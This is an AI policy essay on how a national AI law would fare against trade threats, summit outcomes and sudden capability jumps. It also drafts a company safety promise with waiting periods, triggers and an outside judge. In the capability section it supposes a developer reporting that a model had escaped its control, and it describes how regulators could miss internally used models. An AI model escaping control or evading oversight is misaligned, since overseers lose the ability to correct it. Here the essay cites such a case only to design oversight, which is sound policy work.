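Canada's digital tax lasted two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Other countries have faced similar pressure over their digital rules. India scrapped its 6 per cent tax on online advertising in April 2025 while it was seeking a trade deal with the United States. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on advanced chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. In November, South Korea promised that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against those companies. Its general AI law still took effect in January 2026, although the government promised at least a year without fines.

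The draft gives a trading partner less to attack than a digital tax does. It raises no money, covers domestic and foreign developers alike, and copies its reporting deadline from an American state. The minister also could not quietly give way to a tariff threat, because such a threat is not a ground for postponement and the government would have to ask Parliament to change the date.

Parliament might well agree, and the draft is weakest here. If the country sells $60 billion of goods a year to the partner and its exporters bear half of the threatened 10 per cent tariff, the law would cost them $3 billion a year. A government could reasonably give up the power to delay releases to avoid that loss. Because the parts are separate, it could still keep incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A threat to cut off chips would be harder to resist if the country was building data centres.

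### If the summit adopts a weaker text

A weak text is the most likely outcome of the talks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that international meetings have shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

If the summit only issues a declaration, testing before release begins on 1 May 2028 as planned. If it produces a binding duty to report incidents within 15 days, the regulator compares that with the national 72-hour limit and keeps the stricter national rule. Officials will come under pressure to call the two equivalent, so the regulator should publish its comparison and let companies and campaigners challenge it in court.

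The draft does not protect against a treaty that, like the digital tax deal, would forbid stricter national rules. A government that signed one would have to repeal part of its own law. The law can require a published comparison and a vote in Parliament before ratification, but a later parliament could repeal that requirement.

Some negotiators would say that the country should have held its law back as a bargaining chip. Ritchie argues instead that a government with a law in place has more to trade and better evidence about what works. In Hoel's model of climate talks, however, early action weakens the bargaining position of the country that takes it. The draft avoids most of this problem because its requirement to test before release has not yet taken effect when the summit meets, and the country can offer to suspend it in return for a strong common rule.

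### If capabilities jump before the fixed date

The first duties begin ten months before the requirement to test models before release. If the time horizon METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about sevenfold in those ten months. The early start is meant for such a jump. If a developer reported in December 2027 that a model had escaped its control, the regulator could require tests two weeks later instead of in May 2028.

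The clause is triggered only if somebody notices the jump. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, and if nothing goes wrong it has nothing to report. The regulator has no right to see such a model, so it could miss the jump. Controls on internal use abroad would close this gap, but they require the cooperation of the countries where the developers work. Until such controls exist, the country has to rely on whistleblowers, on foreign governments that share what they know, and on companies that volunteer early access.

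An early start would not help against a dangerous model that someone has already published for download. A regulator set up in July might also be unable to run a full testing programme by December, so the government would have to hire staff and sign contracts with testers before it knew whether it needed them.

### Rewriting a company's promise

A company can draft its own promise in the same way. Anthropic's current clause leaves it to Anthropic to judge what its rivals are doing, and it has no end date. The version below covers one safeguard, the waiting period before a new model helps build the next one, which Anthropic set at 14 days as a trial.

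| Part | Draft promise |
|---|---|
| Floor | We will wait at least 14 days after finishing each frontier model, whatever our rivals do. |
| Trigger | We will wait 60 days once any two of four named rivals have published the same promise and outside evaluators have confirmed that they are keeping it. |
| Judge | An evaluator with a fixed three-year term, whom we cannot dismiss, will decide within 30 days whether the trigger has been met, and will publish the reasons. |
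| End date | If the trigger has not been met by 31 December 2027, we will wait 30 days from then on without it. |

Two rivals are enough to trigger the longer wait, so no single company can block it. OpenAI has begun to admit outside evaluators, who could soon check its conduct, but at least one more rival would have to admit them too.

The company would probably object first to the time. At four frontier models a year, a 30-day wait would total 120 days a year and a 60-day wait 240. Its staff could use the older model in the meantime, so not all of that time would be lost, but a rival that did not wait would gain on it. This is a serious objection to a 60-day wait when only two rivals are bound. The company could ask for three, but that would make the trigger easier to block.

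Its lawyers would raise the antitrust risk of matching promises. They would also point out that investors in a listed company could sue if it broke a promise it had presented as firm. That risk helps make the promise believable, and a company that wants to avoid it can say plainly that it is only stating an intention.

An outside judge would see trade secrets and could make mistakes. A confidentiality agreement and a quick appeal to a second evaluator would deal with much of this, though the company would still lose some control over its schedule. The company might also object that nobody can define a "frontier model" well enough, and that a competitor could avoid the wait by calling each new system a minor update. The judge would therefore also need the power to decide whether a system is a new frontier model or a minor update.

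The company's strongest objection concerns developers outside the list. If a careless competitor in another country were about to overtake it, the company would want to drop the 30-day wait. The promise could allow this for 90 days at a time if the judge agreed that the evidence was good and published as much of it as security permitted. The 14-day minimum would remain. A company certain that a few days would decide the race would refuse even that, however the promise was worded.
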